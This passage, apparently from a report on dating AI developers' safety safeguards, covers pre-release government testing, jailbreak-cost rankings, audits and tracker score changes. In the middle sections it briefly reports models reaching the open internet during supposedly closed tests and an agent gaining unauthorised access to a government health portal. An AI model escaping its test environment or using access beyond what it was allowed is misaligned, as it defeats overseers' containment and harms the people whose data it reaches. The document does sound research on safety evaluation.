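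The first report relied partly on an unnamed source in the British government. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later provided better evidence by acknowledging the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. A tracker can therefore record a UK test of this model as absent rather than unknown.

The press went further and called this a first. TNW reports that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, while ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports only that it was a first for Anthropic. Neither claim fits well with Politico's April 2024 report that three of the four developers from the Bletchley summit had not yet given the institute early access. The claims are probably true only of the period since such tests became routine, so a tracker shouldn't use them to fill in earlier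 dates.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official called this the policy for every new frontier model, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The request may explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. The institute did, however, test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. US authorities may have already finished reviewing Astra, or the request may have come later or been applied unevenly.

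The request also covered the models that the two companies released on 22 September, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Neither company had answered his questions when the article appeared. A record of UK tests for that month would look like this:

| Model | UK test before release | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Statements by the UK government and the institute's director |
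| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | The director's letter |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Unknown | Reports of the White House request |

On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release. Asked how long this would last, he said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The renewed access to Anthropic's models remains only an announcement until the institute tests another new Anthropic model before release.

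Whether Anthropic withdrew a safeguard depends on how a tracker defines it. If the tracker counts giving any outside organisation the model before release, nothing changed, because American organisations had it. If it counts only testing by the UK institute, the safeguard was missing for at least one model. The narrower criterion is more informative because testers differ in what they can do. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by TNW that the UK institute has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart.

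### FAR.AI's test of safeguards

Another kind of test involves trying to get past the safeguards. FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested four leading models this way and ranked them in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published on 29 July 2026. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and FAR.AI calls one universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

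| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

$14,000 is about 240 times $58, and the true ratio could be higher because $14,000 is only a lower limit. Both figures assume a fairly unskilled attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. They are useful for comparing models that faced the same attacks, but they don't measure what a crime would actually cost.

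Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which sets out attacks that a frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI based it entirely on defences that other developers already run in their products. Meeting the standard doesn't certify a model as secure, but if a model fails, attackers can break it with techniques that competing models already resist.

Like the Minimal Standard, SaferAI's peer ceiling combines the best of what different developers offer, but it draws on the text of their policies, and no company comes close to reaching it. The Minimal Standard is meant as a floor, and it is better evidence that a measure is feasible because somebody has already built the defence and put it into use. A developer could still object that a feasible measure can require a lot of investment. FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady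 investment, which a smaller company may not be able to match quickly.

The test of Claude Fable 5 supports an entry that strong protection against these attacks was in place by 29 July 2026. It does not show when Anthropic added that protection, which could have been the week before or a year earlier on a previous model. The result also does not identify which safeguard provided the protection. A model may refuse a request because of its training, a filter may block the request, or a monitor may stop the answer, and the attacker sees much the same thing in each case.

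Failures are just as hard to interpret. In August 2025 xAI said Grok 4 had filters against biological and chemical weapons. The low cost of breaking Grok 4.5 a year later could mean that xAI had removed the filters, that it had never extended them to the new model, or that they were running and didn't work well. The test shows that xAI's protections were weak in July 2026, but a tracker can't use it to decide whether to mark the filters as withdrawn.

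Even two findings about the same model can seem to disagree. The US government temporarily restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, after officials found a jailbreak, according to Minval Politika. FAR.AI reported in July that it had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness in between, or the officials' jailbreak may have worked on too few requests to count as universal. Without more detail, the two findings are not enough to conclude that Anthropic strengthened the model between June and July.

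Repeated tests would help more. If FAR.AI ran the same attacks on each new Grok model until a model resisted them, the dates of the last failure and first success would give an adoption interval for stronger protection. The attacks would have to stay the same. Otherwise, a model might pass only because the test had become easier.

### Failures that reveal a missing safeguard

A failure sometimes shows that an announced safeguard was missing on a particular date. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Someone who read only the framework would have had no reason to doubt that promise.

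Several disclosures in 2026 concerned the isolation of the environments where developers test their models, a safeguard that outsiders had no way to observe. TNW reported that in September Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. The same month, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health data portal, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

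An incident is firm evidence about one system on one day. Anthropic's test environments may have been properly closed on most days and badly configured on a few, so a tracker should record each incident against the system and date involved instead of changing the whole company from "implemented" to "absent".

An incident record also needs the dates of both the breach and its disclosure. The Australian breach happened in June but became public on 23 September, so for about three months a tracker would have had no reason to question the relevant safeguard. Recording only the disclosure date puts the failure in the wrong month and perhaps under the wrong version of a framework, while readers who see only the breach date may wonder why earlier editions of the tracker missed it.

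Disclosed incidents are also a biased sample. A developer that investigates its own tests and publishes what it finds will have more failures on record than one that doesn't investigate. Four disclosed incidents at Anthropic and none at another company would therefore be weak evidence that the other company isolates its models better.

### What an audit with inside access would add

Tests and incidents don't show most of what happens inside a company, such as who can access the model weights or whether managers followed the framework when they approved a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify these things. It defines an audit as using access to confidential information to check a company's claims and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere.

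Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

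At the third and fourth levels, auditors take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. According to the paper, neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

The levels let a tracker distinguish degrees of verification. A first-level audit might confirm that a biological weapons filter is running on a particular model, but it might not catch a company that shows auditors one configuration and gives some customers another. At the fourth level, auditors should be able to rule that out.

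An auditor with inside access could also establish when a safeguard began, which an outside test can't do. Suppose a developer claims it has filtered dangerous requests since May. An outsider testing the product in October can confirm only that the filter is in place then. The auditor could look up when engineers first switched it on, check whether they had ever switched it off, and interview the people responsible. The paper's list of useful access includes governance records, training processes and staff interviews, so such an audit could easily cover dates.

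Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. In a dated record, a "verified" entry would then have an end date. If an auditor checked a filter in March and the company replaced it in April, the March finding would not cover the replacement.

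Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI models and could gain from greater demand for audits. The paper does address the more obvious conflict, that a company may choose and pay a friendly auditor. It calls for auditors to disclose financial relationships, for limits on moving between audit and industry jobs, and for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

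Anthropic began something close to this in October 2026. The company announced that it had given six METR employees offices, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. METR is at the top of a three-tier system, which appdated's *Transparenz versus Geschäftsgeheimnisse* describes in German:

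| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow reviews of particular risks | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More extensive information | Without approval, subject to narrow redactions | Faculty, with Accenture, at an early stage |
| 3 | Close to that of an employee | As in tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture from METR's reports. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR may say publicly that Anthropic has removed something and whether METR thinks the removal was justified. This is much better for outsiders than a rule requiring Anthropic's approval before METR publishes, because under that rule they might never learn that a finding existed.

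One objection is that Anthropic chooses its evaluators and assigns them to tiers. Another is that the team is too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people could still answer a narrow question, such as when Anthropic first applied a particular filter to a particular model, if they decided it was worth their time.

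Under the five statuses, the arrangement itself counts as implemented, because Anthropic reports that the access is already in place. METR could verify that by describing what it was able to see. OpenAI has also promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, but that counts only as announced.

### When the law requires the evidence

The evidence discussed so far depends on a developer's willingness to give outsiders access or disclose a failure. Legal duties partly change that. As Stelling and colleagues note, the frameworks that California's Senate Bill 53 requires must also cover developers' internal use of models. Outsiders can't test that use. Because a developer risks a fine for violating its framework, its statement that it follows the framework deserves somewhat more weight than a voluntary promise.

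The possibility of a fine adds little reason to trust that an announced safeguard is in place. It is unclear what counts as a violation, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company like Anthropic, which Minval Politika describes as worth nearly $1 trillion. A developer can also lower its legal risk by writing "may" where it used to write "will". A tracker should therefore compare the developer's wording before and after the law took effect, and not assume that the threat of a fine made every safeguard more reliable.

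Developers may also soon have to disclose more incidents. On 9 October 2026, a new US government task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). If these reports become public and date each incident, they would reduce the advantage of companies that don't disclose incidents voluntarily. Reports that go only to the government would not help an outside tracker.

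Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If auditors checked the same safeguard every year and published the result, a tracker could date the safeguard's adoption to within about twelve months without relying on the developer's word. For safeguards adopted before the first audit, the tracker would know only the latest possible adoption date, unless the auditors also reviewed earlier records.

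## Why scores change when practice may not have

Audits and repeated tests are still rare, so people who follow a developer's safeguards over time usually compare a tracker's scores from one edition to the next. A score can fall because the company dropped a safeguard, but it can also fall because the company published less about a practice it kept, or because the tracker changed its criteria, the companies it compares, or the people who grade them. A record of adoption should show a change at the company only if the company's practice changed.

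### Four causes in one index

The AI Safety Index contains examples of all four.

In August 2025 Anthropic began training its models on users' conversations by default. Until then, it had been the only company in the Index that didn't. The Future of Life Institute gave this change in practice as one reason Anthropic's grade for current harms fell from B- to C+ in the next edition.

Google DeepMind's governance grade rose from D to C- over the same period. The institute credited the company with having "improved governance and accountability mechanisms by sharing details about its whistleblower policy". But a company can share the details of a policy years after adopting it. Google DeepMind answered the survey for the December 2025 edition but not the one for July, so its employees may have had the same protection all along. xAI received a D for governance in late 2025, when it used the survey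 to describe who oversees whistleblowing and how it protects people who report concerns. It didn't answer in 2026, and its grade fell to F, but that drop isn't evidence that xAI changed its policy.

The Future of Life Institute also changed its criteria. It counted lobbying on AI safety laws towards governance in its July 2025 edition and towards information sharing in December.

| Company | Governance, July to December 2025 | Information sharing, July to December 2025 |
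|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- to B- | A- to A- |
| OpenAI | C- to C+ | B to B |
| Google DeepMind | D to C- | B to C |
| Meta | D- to D | D to D- |

In December, reviewers criticised OpenAI, Google and Meta for opposing such laws and praised Anthropic for supporting them. Removing lobbying from governance should therefore have raised the first three companies' governance grades and lowered Anthropic's, and all four grades moved that way. The pattern isn't proof, because OpenAI had also changed its corporate structure and the institute had added three other indicators to information sharing. Still, someone who saw only Google DeepMind's fall from B to C might conclude that the company had become more secretive, even though it started answering the survey in those same months.

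Adding or removing a company can change the average score. The mean score in the Index fell from 1.56 in December 2025 to 1.27 in July 2026. Between those editions, the institute added Mistral, which came last with 0.33. The eight companies in both editions averaged 1.39 in 2026, so adding Mistral accounts for about two fifths of the fall.

### Ratings that started again

SaferAI changed several things at once when it moved from marks out of five, based on all public documents, to percentages based only on safety frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both did worse under the new method. Anthropic got 35% in an early version of the framework ratings and 34% in the study by Stelling and colleagues.

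Readers can't safely attribute any of this fall to what the two companies did, because the narrower scope is a plausible cause. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the two highest scores for safety research on AI Lab Watch's rebuilt scorecard, and SaferAI stopped counting that kind of evidence. A company that publishes a lot outside its framework could lose more points from such a change than one that publishes little. Measuring the loss would require scoring the 2024 documents twice, with and without the outside material.

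Multiplying the old marks by 20 to get percentages wouldn't make them comparable with today's scores, because the steps on SaferAI's current scale are unevenly spaced.

Some changes in the framework ratings have a clear cause. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments vaguer or weaker, and traced how these affected the scores. SaferAI has kept working on the ratings, most recently in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute, so anyone quoting a score should give both the rating date and the framework version.

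AI Lab Watch's scores also can't be joined into a single series, because Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard in May 2025. Microsoft scored 1% for risk assessment on both versions, but since the two versions are different tests, the matching scores don't show that Microsoft did nothing new for a year. The original scorecard also gave points for voluntary commitments, which have no category in the rebuilt one. A company with many promises and few safeguards could therefore have lost points in May 2025 without breaking any promises.

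The second series is also short. It covers about four months, so it can't show much of a trend even on its own terms.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute never replaced its whole method in this way, but it made some changes for every edition.

| Edition | Indicators | Companies | Reviewers | Survey replies | OpenAI's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 6 | 7 | No total on the results page | D+ |
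| July 2025 | 33 | 7 | 6 | 3 of 7 | C (2.10) |
| December 2025 | 35 | 8 | 8 | 5 of 8 | C+ (2.31) |
| July 2026 | 37 | 9 | 7 | 5 of 9 | C (2.28) |

The largest break came after the first edition, when the Future of Life Institute cut its indicators from 42 to 33 and shortened the survey. Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who were on the first panel, didn't grade the second edition, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined. According to a United Nations University article, Anthropic had received a C in 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, and xAI a D-. All four had higher grades by July 2025. Perhaps all four had improved, but one would also expect their grades to rise together after a change in how they were assessed, and the grades alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

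Later changes to the indicators were smaller. For December 2025, the institute dropped two indicators that relied on one-off tests of how well models resist attack, because nobody could repeat those tests on newer models. It replaced them with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and added three indicators for voluntary commitments. In July 2026, it added an indicator on serious incidents and another on military use.

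Only four people have graded all four editions: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell. The institute describes the 2026 panel as largely unchanged and welcomes Robert Trager as its new member, but Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman are no longer listed. Six people graded both of the latest editions.

### OpenAI's fall from C+ to C

The institute's summary table for July 2026 has a downward arrow beside OpenAI because the company's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it has no arrow because both scores earn a C.

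One reviewer who changed one domain grade by a full letter could move the total by about 0.024 if all seven reviewers graded that domain (see the chapter on the Index). If only four did, the total would move by about 0.042 (1 ÷ 4 ÷ 6), which is more than OpenAI's score fell.

The domain grades changed much more than the total. The institute's 2026 domain tables list only letter grades, but each letter corresponds to a range of scores if the institute rounded down, as it did in December 2025.

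| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 3.00 | C+ (2.3 to 2.7) | Down 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Current harms | 1.77 | C (2.0 to 2.3) | Up 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.55 | C+ (2.3 to 2.7) | Unclear |
| Existential safety | 1.00 | D+ (1.3 to 1.7) | Up 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Governance | 2.54 | C (2.0 to 2.3) | Down 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Information sharing | 3.00 | B- (2.7 to 3.0) | Down by up to 0.3 |
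| **Overall** | **2.31** | **2.28** | **Down 0.03** |

The institute put both of its new indicators into current harms, so the other five domains allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI averaged 2.42 on those five in December 2025. In July 2026 its average was between 2.27 and 2.34, calculated by subtracting the possible range for current harms from the total. This fall of roughly 0.1 is several times the published fall because OpenAI's rise in current harms offset most of it.

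The same calculation gives a fall of roughly 0.1 for Anthropic and for Google DeepMind too, so the cause of OpenAI's fall probably isn't something that only OpenAI did. All three companies may have become less careful. The panel may also have become stricter, or the reviewers may have expected more because the models were more capable.

OpenAI's risk assessment grade fell from B to C+ while the company moved from second place to first. In both editions, reviewers complained that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model or obtained a truly independent review of its tests, so those gaps can't explain the fall. In 2026 the institute put more weight on companies' internal use of new models before outside testing is finished. Part of its evidence was OpenAI's own survey answer, so OpenAI may have lost marks for being candid about a practice that other companies share but didn't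 disclose.

The change from C+ to C is therefore not evidence that OpenAI adopted or withdrew any safeguard.

### An index with new questions

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has a similar history, and its researchers documented the changes unusually well. The index scores companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents this as progress followed by a reversal. But the researchers changed how they gathered information in 2024, and in 2025 they changed the questions too.

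| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Source of the information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The original 100 | The researchers' own search | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The same 100 | Reports from the companies | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | A new 100 | Reports from 7 companies, the researchers' own search for 6 | 40 |

The indicators stayed the same from 2023 to 2024, so different questions can't explain the 21-point rise. Much of it came from the reports, in which companies published information for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several stated, for example, that they used no human labour to create their training data. A company could gain points for such a statement without changing how it built its models.

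This was a real improvement in transparency, which the index measures, but it would mislead someone who used the scores to date safeguards. If a company had limited access to its models' weights since 2021 but first mentioned this in its 2024 report, that person would date the safeguard three years too late.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers had said in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that they would adjust the indicators as the field changed, and in 2025 they rewrote the list. They asked for more detail about training data, such as the five largest sources of each kind, and merged several indicators on risks. They also added companies that had never taken part, including xAI, which scored 14.

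Adding companies can't be the whole explanation, since Wan and colleagues also list the changes for six companies that they had scored in both years:

| Company | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Submitted a report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Down 2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Down 5 | No |
| Google | Down 6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Down 14 | Yes |
| Meta | Down 29 | Yes |
| Mistral | Down 37 | No |

These companies lost an average of 15.5 points. Harder questions could lower everyone's score, but they would have to affect some companies far more than others to produce losses as different as 2 and 37 points. Mistral's loss may be partly due to its missing report. Meta submitted a report and still lost nearly half its score, so a real drop in disclosure is more likely in its case, though the new questions may have lowered its score more than Amazon's.

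The clearest evidence of a retreat comes from AI21 Labs, a developer outside this table. In 2024 it disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it didn't. Both sets of indicators cover these three subjects, so the change in questions can't explain the difference. The finding is small, but it supports a dated entry, which the fall from 58 to 40 doesn't.

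### Disagreement and agreement between trackers

Two trackers can also score the same company very differently at about the same time. In 2025 SaferAI gave Meta 21% and AI Lab Watch gave it 5%.

SaferAI's researchers give Meta credit for the text of its safety framework, whether or not Meta has acted on it. The framework defines its thresholds by the outcomes Meta wants to prevent and explains how a risk could lead to harm more clearly than some other frameworks do. Stein-Perlman looked for what Meta had done and found little except research. Research accounts for 3.9 of Meta's 4.6 points, which he rounded up to 5%. SaferAI gives no credit for research papers, so the two scores rest on almost entirely different evidence.

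Both scores can be right, because Meta had specified a fair number of safeguards but there was little public evidence that it had implemented them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers reached a similar split in December 2025, when they gave Meta 1.62 for its safety framework and 0.33 for existential safety, which includes monitoring and control of models inside the company. Averaging 21% and 5% to get 13% would hide this difference between specifying safeguards and publicly showing that they were implemented. The gap of 16 percentage points is not meaningful either, because 100% represents the standards of a mature industry on one scale and Stein-Perlman's own list of desirable actions on the other.

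Agreement between trackers can mislead as well. Anthropic ranks first in SaferAI's ratings, AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the three assessments were fully separate. The Future of Life Institute's Index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence that SaferAI supplied for its domain on safety frameworks. Its indicator on technical safety research starts from AI Lab Watch's list of publications and adds newer papers and more companies.

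Roughly 21% (5/24) of the Index's overall score depends directly on the two trackers. Safety frameworks make up a sixth of the score, and technical research makes up a twenty-fourth, assuming the reviewers weight the four indicators in its domain equally. The rest of the score often depends on the same company documents that the trackers use.

The overlap was probably larger in July 2025, because the institute then imported SaferAI's assessment of the frameworks. From the next edition on, the institute's own panel did all the scoring. This made the judgements more independent, but not the evidence. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked a paragraph in a framework, seven reviewers working from their material could easily miss it too.

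Agreement between trackers is stronger evidence when they rely on different sources. The institute finished collecting evidence for its 2026 edition on 3 June, and its panel gave xAI a failing grade on current harms. FAR.AI published its attacks on leading models on 29 July, too late for the panel to use, and found xAI's Grok 4.5 the cheapest to break. It attacked the model instead of reading xAI's documents. The two findings concern different models and partly different harms, but they support each other better than two readings of the same framework would. Several trackers may all rely on one piece of evidence when they agree that a company has a safeguard, so the number of independent pieces of evidence matters more than the number of trackers.

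### What would make the scores comparable

A tracker that changes its criteria could rescore old documents under the new criteria. This is the best remedy for SaferAI, because old frameworks still exist as texts with version numbers. It would take a lot of work, though, since scoring even one earlier version from each of the twelve developers on all 65 criteria would mean another 780 scores, each with quotations and reasons.

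Using both methods for just one edition takes less work. Statistical offices do something similar when they change the basket of goods behind a price index. They price the old and new baskets for the same period, then link the two series at that point. If Stein-Perlman had scored the companies both ways in May 2025, readers could have seen how much of each change came from his new criteria. This would have roughly doubled the work for that edition, a serious burden for a project run by one person.

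Neither version of this remedy can recover evidence that nobody collected. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked companies for more detail about their ties to outside testers. It can regrade the old answers but can't get a 2025 answer to a question it first asked in 2026. A reviewer who knows that a company later broke a promise may also judge the original promise more harshly, and hiding the date from reviewers would be difficult because every grading sheet names the models.

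Comparing only unchanged indicators requires no new scoring, but it leaves out whatever the tracker's publisher has just judged important. For the AI Safety Index, that would mean ignoring military use and wrongful-death cases. Because the institute publishes grades only for whole domains, the comparison of OpenAI's five unchanged domains also had to drop all nine indicators on current harms to exclude two new ones. For Stanford's index, Wan and colleagues describe only the indicators on computing power and training methods as largely unchanged, and these are 12 of the 100. An indicator can also keep its name while its measurement changes, as when a survey question becomes more precise.

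The institute could apply the same idea to its panel by publishing the average grades of the six reviewers who took part in both of the latest editions. Outsiders can't do this because the individual grades are confidential. The calculation would take minutes. But not every reviewer grades every domain, so some averages might include only two or three people's grades, and those reviewers might be able to work out one another's grades.

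The third remedy is a change log, in which the tracker lists every changed score with the old value, the new value and the reason. Stelling and colleagues argue for such logs in developers' frameworks, and their argument applies equally to trackers. If SaferAI's researchers lower a score because they reread a passage and changed their minds, a one-line note would stop readers from wrongly recording that the developer had withdrawn a safeguard.

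The AI Safety Index shows why the log has to track each indicator separately. The Future of Life Institute wrote in December 2025 that it had kept 32 of 34 earlier indicators, but its July report lists 33, and comparing the two lists shows that it kept 31. The institute's first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), exists as two files, with December 2024 and May 2025 in their titles. Both covers are dated 11 December 2024, so a reader can't tell from them whether the institute corrected anything in between.

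Keeping a log takes less work than rescoring, though assessors may dislike it for other reasons. They would have to admit mistakes in public, and a company could use each admission to dispute its other scores. A panel with confidential grades would also find it hard to explain a changed average without revealing who changed their mind. A tracker that can manage only one remedy should still choose the log, and keep its old criteria and evidence online beside it so that anyone with the time can do the rescoring later.

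## Building a dated record of adoption

Enough dated material is already public for readers to work out, at least roughly, when each developer adopted a safeguard. They need only a spreadsheet and don't have to wait for trackers to publish change logs.

### A procedure

1. **Define the safeguard in a sentence that a stranger could apply.** "Has a safety framework" is too loose. "Has published its own document, final or draft, on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its frontier models" is better. It counts xAI's draft of February 2025 and leaves out the IBM and Samsung documents. It also leaves out the shared commitments that, according to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai signed with a Chinese state research institute, because none of the three companies wrote them as its own policy.
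2. **Fix the list of developers before looking for evidence.** Otherwise, companies tend to end up on the list because they adopted the safeguard.
3. **Collect every version of each relevant document and save a copy.** Note when the document took effect and when the public could first read it. Anthropic (2026) released an updated policy on reporting breaches to its staff in February 2026 but posted it on its website only on 24 March.
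4. **Give each piece of evidence its own row.** The row should hold the developer, the model if there is one, the status, the date, the exact words and the source.
5. **Record "absent" only if somebody reports an absence.** A search that finds nothing gives "unknown".
6. **Keep checking after the safeguard appears.** The developer may weaken or drop it.

Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons are part of a stricter set of protections that the company calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). On 15 October 2024, Anthropic described the planned filters and said its teams were still building them. In February 2026, when it announced the latest rewrite of its framework, Anthropic (2026) said it had activated the ASL-3 safeguards for "relevant models" in May 2025.

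| Date | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic describes the filters and says it is still building them | Specified, not yet implemented |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates them for certain models | Implemented |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them | Still specified |

The October statement is unusually useful because companies rarely say publicly that a safeguard isn't ready. It gives a firm start to the adoption interval, which runs from 15 October 2024 to the end of May 2025, about seven and a half months. When a source gives only a month, the cautious choice is to use the last day for evidence that a safeguard was in place and the first day for evidence that it wasn't.

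Anthropic said in the same October document that many of the planned security measures were already in place, so the interval applies to the filters but not to everything under the ASL-3 label.

### From one developer to many

For each developer, L is the last date with evidence that the safeguard was absent, and R is the first date with evidence that it was present. The developer adopted the safeguard after L and no later than R. L is open if nobody has reported an absence, and R is open if nobody has yet reported a presence.

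These dates set limits on the share of developers that had adopted the safeguard by any date t:

- Lowest possible share = developers with R on or before t ÷ all developers on the list
- Highest possible share = developers with L before t ÷ all developers on the list

A developer with an open L counts towards the highest share because it could have adopted the safeguard at any time. The formulas also assume that no developer has withdrawn the safeguard.

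Statisticians call such data interval-censored. They meet the same problem in survival analysis, the study of the time until an event, such as a death or a machine failure. If a patient tests negative for an infection in January and positive in June, the doctor knows the infection began between the two tests but not on which day.

### When developers published their frameworks

Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, into effect on 19 September 2023. METR describes it as the first policy of its kind, so no other developer had one that day.

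METR's successive comparisons put limits on the adoption dates of the remaining frameworks. The March 2025 edition (METR, 2025) already lists all twelve frameworks. According to that edition, the previous comparison, from August 2024, covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

METR's August 2024 comparison is evidence that three developers had a framework at the time, but it is not evidence either way about the other nine. METR said only which policies it had compared, and a developer could have published a framework that METR left out.

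NVIDIA has a narrower interval. METR dates its public list of frameworks to 8 February 2025, and in an early version it named NVIDIA as a company that had not yet published a framework. NVIDIA had published one by the end of March.

| Developer | Last evidence of absence (L) | First evidence of presence (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18 September 2023 | 19 September 2023 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 19 September 2023 | 31 August 2024 |
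| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | 19 September 2023 | 31 March 2025 |
| NVIDIA | 8 February 2025 | 31 March 2025 |
| 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | 1 December 2025 | None |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | 3 June 2026 | None |

The dates in the last two rows come from METR's count of twelve publishers in December 2025 and the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets for summer 2026. Both organisations track named companies that have no framework, so their findings are better evidence of absence than a failed search, though they could still have missed a document.

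A tracker could shrink most of the intervals by finding each company's own announcement. For example, xAI's draft came out in February 2025, so its R could move a month earlier. That wouldn't change any of the shares below, because none of the three dates falls in that month.

### How the choice of companies changes the answer

According to the table, between three and eleven companies had published frameworks by 31 December 2024. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled that year, to at least twelve. If the number was exactly twelve, at most five companies had frameworks at the start of the year, rather than the eleven the table allows. This doesn't show when any particular company published its framework.

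The shares for three dates and three lists of companies are then:

| Date | Twenty Seoul signatories | Twelve publishers | Nine companies in the AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 15% to 25% | 25% to 42% | 33% to 56% |
| 30 November 2025 | 60% | 100% | 56% |
| 3 June 2026 | 60% to 90% | 100% | 56% |

Three accurate reports from November 2025 could therefore say that 56%, 60% or 100% of developers had published a framework.

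The 100% is useless as an adoption rate because the list includes only companies that have published. The list can still help with other questions, such as how long later publishers took to follow Anthropic. The Seoul signatories are the right group for measuring how many companies published after promising to. The nine companies in the Index are better for measuring adoption among leading developers worldwide, since they include Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul pledge.

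The result for the signatories is less precise for June 2026 than for November 2025. Twelve had published and two, Mistral and Z.ai, had not, but the record has no later check on the remaining six, so any of them could have published since. To stay precise, a record of adoption needs recent evidence of which developers have not adopted a safeguard, as well as news of those that have.

### The Turnbull estimator

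Statisticians often want a single curve instead of a lowest and a highest share. The standard method for interval-censored data is the Turnbull estimator, published in 1976 by Bruce Turnbull. It searches for the curve that makes the observed intervals most likely. It starts with a guess, spreads each developer's possible adoption date across its interval in proportion to that guess, averages the results into a new guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

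For the twelve publishers it gives an answer that is plainly wrong. Anthropic belongs in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong in the period up to August 2024, and NVIDIA belongs in February or March 2025. The other eight could belong in either of those two periods, so the estimator divides them in the same two-to-one ratio as the three developers it can place. About 5.33 of the eight go into the earlier period, and the estimated share by 31 August 2024 is:

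(1 + 2 + 5.33) ÷ 12 = 0.69, or 69%

But no more than five of the twelve, or 42%, had published even four months later.

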